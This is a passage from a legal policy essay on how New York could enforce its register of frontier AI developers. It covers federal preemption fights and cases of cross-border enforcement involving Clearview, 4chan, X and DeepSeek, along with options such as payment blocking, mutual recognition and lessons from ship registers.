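Congress could replace New York's register, because a valid federal statute overrides state law. So far it has declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration has tried to curb state AI laws without a statute. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Justice Department created it on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March. In June it had still not published the list, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026)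 noted that the delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, which was waiting for the list before considering a national disclosure standard.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace state AI laws that conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission can displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right about the executive order, which directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute. An agency can sometimes displace state law, but only with authority from Congress, and a policy statement is weak evidence that Congress has granted it.

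The main lawsuit so far is xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI Act, filed on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined it two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that department officials said the law would force developers to build ideology into their products. The department's complaint did not mention effects on interstate trade, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, so even a victory might have done little to settle whether a state may require a register of company names.

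Colorado then replaced the law in May with a milder one based on notices. Under a court order, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules in November to file a motion to block the new law, and the state cannot enforce that law until 14 days after a ruling on any such motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

No lawsuit against the RAISE Act had surfaced by early December 2026. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March (Davis Polk 2026), so a developer suing now to stop it before 1 January would have to explain a delay of more than eight months. In September, a federal judge refused to suspend a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

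### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious bill in Congress, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would create a federal register. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Its registration clause copies New York's almost word for word, including the ownership lists and the three contacts. The clause drops the words about New York, requires renewal every year and raises the penalty to $10,000 a day. Like New York's law, it does not mention contracts.

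The July version would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the RAISE Act among the laws that version targets.

That might not be enough to remove New York's register. A list of owners and addresses is not information about catastrophic risk, and the word "new" could be read to let existing duties survive. Developers would reply that Congress put its own register in the section on transparency and is unlikely to have wanted them to file the same form twice. Both readings are possible, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

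The clause would treat the loss of legal effect differently depending on which law imposed it. The July version preserves generally applicable state laws, which should include ordinary contract law on illegal bargains. A New York statute cancelling the contracts of unregistered AI developers would not be generally applicable. If the federal act displaced the duty to register, it would also displace that sanction.

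Trahan has since changed course, and a new outline of 19 November would set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

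Industry still wants one national rule. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, warned on 1 December that inconsistent state requirements could drive smaller services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak objection to registration, because the companies concerned are large enough to fill in a second form. It is a much stronger objection to loss of effect, because a developer's standard contract could be enforceable in Ohio, suspended in New York and void in a third state.

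Under a federal minimum, someone would have to decide whether New York's register was more protective than the national one. If a court compared only the two registers, New York's would probably be preempted, because it has a lower penalty and less frequent renewals. New York could argue that its version was stricter if it also barred unregistered developers from collecting their fees. This gives the state an incentive to add the sanction that is hardest to defend under the Commerce Clause.

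## Enforcing registration against a provider abroad

New York may have the legal authority to make a developer in Hangzhou register, but be unable to collect the daily charges if it doesn't. If the developer kept money in a Manhattan bank, the state could get a court order and take the charges from the account. If the developer had no assets in the United States, New York would have to ask a Chinese court for help, and the court would almost certainly refuse.

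Courts in most countries will not collect another government's penalties. The US Supreme Court stated the rule in *The Antelope* (1825): "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) it limited the rule to penalties for offences against the public, so the rule does not cover compensation owed to a private person. A Buffalo customer with a New York judgment for a $90,000 refund therefore has some chance of collecting it in China, where a Wuhan court in 2017 recognised a California judgment over a share sale. New York itself has almost no chance of collecting the $365,000 it claims in daily charges.

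### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied more than 60 billion images from the web and sells police forces a tool that searches them for a face. Between 2022 and 2024, Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million for breaking EU privacy law. France added €5.2 million when Clearview did not comply. Clearview has no establishment in the EU, and the Austrian privacy group noyb says it has not paid, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. It also has not appointed the EU representative that privacy law requires, according to Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*.

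Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and the two sides still dispute whether it had the power to do so. A tribunal ruled for Clearview in 2023, and a higher tribunal ruled for the regulator in 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No ruling had appeared by early December. Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If so, the order is a greater threat to the company than the fine.

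A Canadian appeal court also ruled against Clearview in February 2026, holding that British Columbia's privacy law can cover a foreign company even after it stops doing business in the province (Borden Ladner Gervais, *Beyond BC*, 2026). None of these rulings gives a regulator assets to seize. In the United States, where Clearview has assets, it settled a class action in 2025 by promising the claimants a share of the company's value.

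In late 2025 noyb instead filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could expose Clearview's executives to prison. The threat of prison could sway executives who want to visit Europe, even if their company has no assets there.

### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan is an American message board with over 20 million monthly visitors, about 1.4 million of them British, according to Katten Muchin Rosenman's *dear ofcom your case is legally void*. In October 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act after accusing it of ignoring requests for information. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks on pornography, with further penalties of up to £800 a day until 1 June. 4chan had already said it would not pay such fines, and its lawyer responded to the March fines with an AI-generated cartoon of a hamster, according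 to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* (2026).

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because the forums were using American courts as a "sword" rather than a "shield", according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*. But the judge added that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where courts generally refuse foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce penal ones. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) treats these remarks as settling the matter, but Byrne is 4chan's lawyer. The remarks are not binding, because they were not needed to decide the case, but they are still a fair guide to what Ofcom could expect.

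Ofcom's wider record is very poor on collecting fines but much better on changing providers' conduct. By 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million, and two providers had paid £135,000 between them, as Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, told a House of Lords committee. The amount paid was less than 2% of the total. By the end of October, nine of the 11 had introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or left the British market, according to LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*.

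Ofcom lets sites block British visitors instead of adopting safety measures, according to its *UK children protected from more high-risk sites*. A register could work the same way, since a developer that blocks users in New York no longer needs to file there. But under British law, a site that leaves can also avoid paying its fine, because Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site merely because a fine is unpaid. Griffiths would like Parliament to change that.

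Most of these providers are small, and many have no British assets. Companies with British assets tend to fight in the British courts. Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's demands for data in London and lost on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*. A developer above New York's $500 million revenue threshold probably resembles Meta more than 4chan.

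The provider's home country can also retaliate. According to a passage quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), two bills in Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would let Americans sue foreign regulators over what Byrne calls censorship. An American developer told to publish its safety plans in Europe might argue that this is censorship, though a demand for a company's name and address hardly is.

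### Brazil's suspension of X

Brazil got X to comply in 39 days. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office during a dispute with the country's Supreme Court over orders to block accounts. On 28 August Justice Alexandre de Moraes gave the company 24 hours to name a legal representative in Brazil. X did not, and on 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block it. Anyone who reached X through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day.

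The court also took 18.35 million reais from frozen bank accounts to cover X's earlier fines. About 11 million of this belonged to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet business. On 18 September X briefly became available again after it moved its traffic to new network addresses, and the court imposed another fine. X named a representative two days later. It returned on 8 October, after fines totalling 28.6 million reais, or about $5.2 million, were paid.

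Brazil's dispute with X is the closest precedent for an AI register, because Brazil was enforcing a duty to have somebody answerable in the country. Unlike the Europeans pursuing Clearview, Brazil could seize money, and X wanted to regain some 20 million users there. The case would be a poor model in one respect, because Starlink was a separate business and its other investors paid for a dispute in which they had no part.

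### Italy and DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its apps disappeared from the Italian app stores and were still missing a year later, according to Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek e allucinazioni*.

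Yet DeepSeek cooperated with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority. In December 2025 the authority closed a case about false answers after DeepSeek made binding promises, including one to display a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Italians could evidently still reach the chatbot after the apps were removed, since the warning would otherwise have been pointless.

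DeepSeek had little to lose by adding a banner, and doing so avoided a possible fine. A provider has about as little to lose by filing a short form. Similarly, in South Korea, new downloads stopped in February 2025 after DeepSeek admitted neglecting some privacy rules, and the service was available again by the end of April, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026).

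### Where a state can act inside its own borders

A state that cannot enforce registration directly against a foreign provider can still give orders to the local companies between the provider and its users. The table ranks these companies for a foreign developer that earns most of its money from businesses.

| Rank | Where the state acts | Reach | Cost | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business customers | Most paid use, but not private users | Low, once software does the checking | A reseller that hides which model it uses |
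| 2 | Payment firms | Customers who pay by card, but not users of free services | Low, with few firms to instruct | Bank transfers, cryptocurrency or a foreign reseller |
| 3 | Cloud hosts | Models running on rented computers | Low for the state, higher for customers who must move | The provider's own data centres abroad |
| 4 | App stores | Phone users | Very low, since two companies run the main stores | The provider's website |
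| 5 | Network blocking | Nearly everyone in the country | High, and it cuts off lawful users too | A VPN or a new web address |

Enforcement starts with business customers because the state can locate and fine them. The Buffalo manufacturer, for example, has a factory in the state's reach, and the state can fine it for not checking its supplier's registration. Governments are also large customers, and in October 2026 the United States barred DeepSeek from all federal systems, according to Punto Informatico's *Ban di DeepSeek in tutti i sistemi federali negli USA*.

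Payment firms are better targets for enforcement than cloud hosts because a Chinese developer can run its model in China but still has to collect its fees from New York. British law already lets Ofcom ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers drop a site that breaks its safety duties, according to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*.

For a free chatbot aimed at the public, app stores would be the first place to enforce registration. When the EU's ban on apps that make fake nude images took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users (Stanciuc 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

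Network blocking has a mixed record. In October 2025 an English judge ordered six internet providers to block four websites selling fake or unlicensed weight-loss drugs, and British traffic to three of them fell sharply. *Novo Nordisk v BT and others*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that the drug maker, Novo Nordisk, then found over 130 more such sites and that some sellers registered mirror addresses. AI tools now help pirates create new sites in bulk, according to *MPA applauds UK High Court site-blocking order* (Mann, 2026). A frontier developer would find it harder than a drug counterfeiter to keep switching addresses, because its customers' software calls a fixed address and their lawyers would notice the changes. Blocking would probably stop ordinary companies from using a blocked system, but not individuals with a VPN.

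### Weights that anyone can download

None of these measures affects a model that users have already downloaded. An engineering firm in Turin can run one of DeepSeek's open models on its own server whether or not DeepSeek has an app, a website or a bank account.

Sites that host open models could take an unregistered one down. This would stop casual users, but anyone with a copy can post it elsewhere. The state would do better to put the duty on companies that offer the model commercially, as with altered copies. The largest open models need servers that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so many of these companies depend on a cloud host, which could check their registration. This approach would not reach someone running a smaller model at home.

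Refusing to enforce an unregistered developer's licence could backfire if the developer gives its weights away. Such a developer has no fees to lose, but its licence may forbid dangerous uses. If courts refused to enforce the licence, they would free users from those restrictions.

### When the court only has to refuse

Suppose a manufacturer in Buffalo owes an unregistered developer in Hangzhou $2 million for a year's use of its model, and New York has barred unregistered developers from enforcing their supply contracts. If the developer sues in New York, the judge dismisses the claim, and nobody has to find the developer's assets or ask China for help. This is the main advantage of loss of legal effect as a sanction against foreign providers, provided that the rule survives a Commerce Clause challenge.

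The developer could instead sue in Hangzhou and ask a New York court to enforce the judgment. A New York judge has to enforce a California judgment on the same facts, but may refuse to enforce a Chinese one that offends New York's public policy. The sanction is therefore stronger against a developer in Hangzhou than against one in San Francisco. It still wouldn't protect a manufacturer with a factory in China, because a Chinese court could seize the factory.

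Arbitration leaves a wider gap in enforcement. Most countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitrators' awards, and American judges read its public-policy exception narrowly. In *Parsons & Whittemore* (1974), a federal appeals court limited the exception to awards that would violate the enforcing country's "most basic notions of morality and justice". Failure to register an AI system is unlikely to qualify. An unregistered developer whose contract sends disputes to arbitrators in Singapore could therefore win an award there and probably collect on it in the United States, unless Congress passed a law to prevent it.

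The sanction has no effect on a provider that never needs a court, such as 4chan, which is free for most visitors, or a chatbot whose subscribers pay in advance. If those subscribers had a right to reclaim prepaid fees, they would have to pursue the money abroad themselves, though their claim would be stronger than the state's because it is private.

### Recognition, sharing and certification

The surest way to make the Hangzhou developer pay a fine is for a Chinese authority to collect it. EU countries collect fines for one another under rules adopted in 2005, so German authorities can collect a Dutch speeding fine from a driver who lives in Germany.

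Countries could also recognise each other's register entries. A developer that had filed in New York would give the EU its entry number instead of filing again, and each side would act on the other's suspensions. But New York records a company and its owners, while the European Commission's list names models, so the two registers would need a common form before an entry in one could replace an entry in the other.

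Sharing filings is easier than recognising them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. State regulators run one such platform, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, in which a mortgage lender keeps a single record and each state decides separately whether to license it. New York's AI office is part of the state's financial regulator, so it would have existing arrangements to build on. Narayan is mainly concerned about powerful models that developers use internally, which other states might otherwise never learn about. The proposal would give other states the information that developers have reported to New York, but it would not give any state more power over a developer that does not report to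 it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed putting pressure on governments. An international body would check whether each jurisdiction regulates its own developers properly and certify those that do. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling AI chips to those jurisdictions. Keeping an honest register could be one of the conditions for certification.

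Aviation shows that such pressure can work. In May 2021 the US aviation authority found Mexico's safety oversight below international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Goods are harder to police than flights, because a connector designed with an uncertified model looks like any other connector. Officials can track shipments of chips more easily. The plan is weakest against the countries that matter most, the United States and China, because excluding either would badly hurt everyone else.

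Governments have not agreed to anything close to mutual enforcement of AI registration. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 together with ten companies. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. These promises do not oblige a country to recognise another's register or collect its fines, and the United States and China did not sign.

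### Flags of convenience

Recognition would give developers a reason to choose the easiest register, as shipowners have done for a century. An owner in Athens can register a tanker in Liberia without going there, and the company that manages the Liberian register has its head office in Virginia. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's fleet by carrying capacity. The law of the sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but in the *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)* case (1999) an international tribunal held that other states cannot use a weak link to challenge a registration.

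Port inspections have offset much of the harm done by lax ship registers. Under a 1982 agreement, European and Canadian authorities inspect foreign ships, detain dangerous ones and rank flags by how often their ships are detained. Ships from badly ranked flags are inspected more often, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have registers that are easy on owners, yet both have ranked well for years, so a lenient register need not be full of unsafe ships.

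A ship with no valid registration is more vulnerable than one registered in a lax country, because any navy may board it on the high seas. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala*, which claimed Djibouti's flag, after Djibouti said the ship was not on its register.

A developer gains nothing under New York's present law by registering in Panama, because the duty to register comes from operating a model in New York. That would change if New York agreed to accept Panama's entries. If it does agree, it should keep the power to question any developer that sells in the state, much as a port can inspect any ship that docks. It should also publish how often each foreign register's entries are false, and stop accepting entries from the registers with the highest rates.

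Companies run by AI are more exposed to this problem than models are, because courts in many countries recognize a company if it is valid under the law of the place where it is registered. If one country let such companies register without naming a human being, a supplier in Stuttgart could be left with a debtor it cannot trace. German courts can partly address this for companies from outside the EU, because they look at where people actually manage the business. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a German partnership, whose members are personally liable for its debts. A 1954 treaty protects American companies, including those registered in Delaware, from this treatment. This approach would also be hard to apply to a company whose only manager is an AI on a rented server, because a judge would first have to decide where that manager is.
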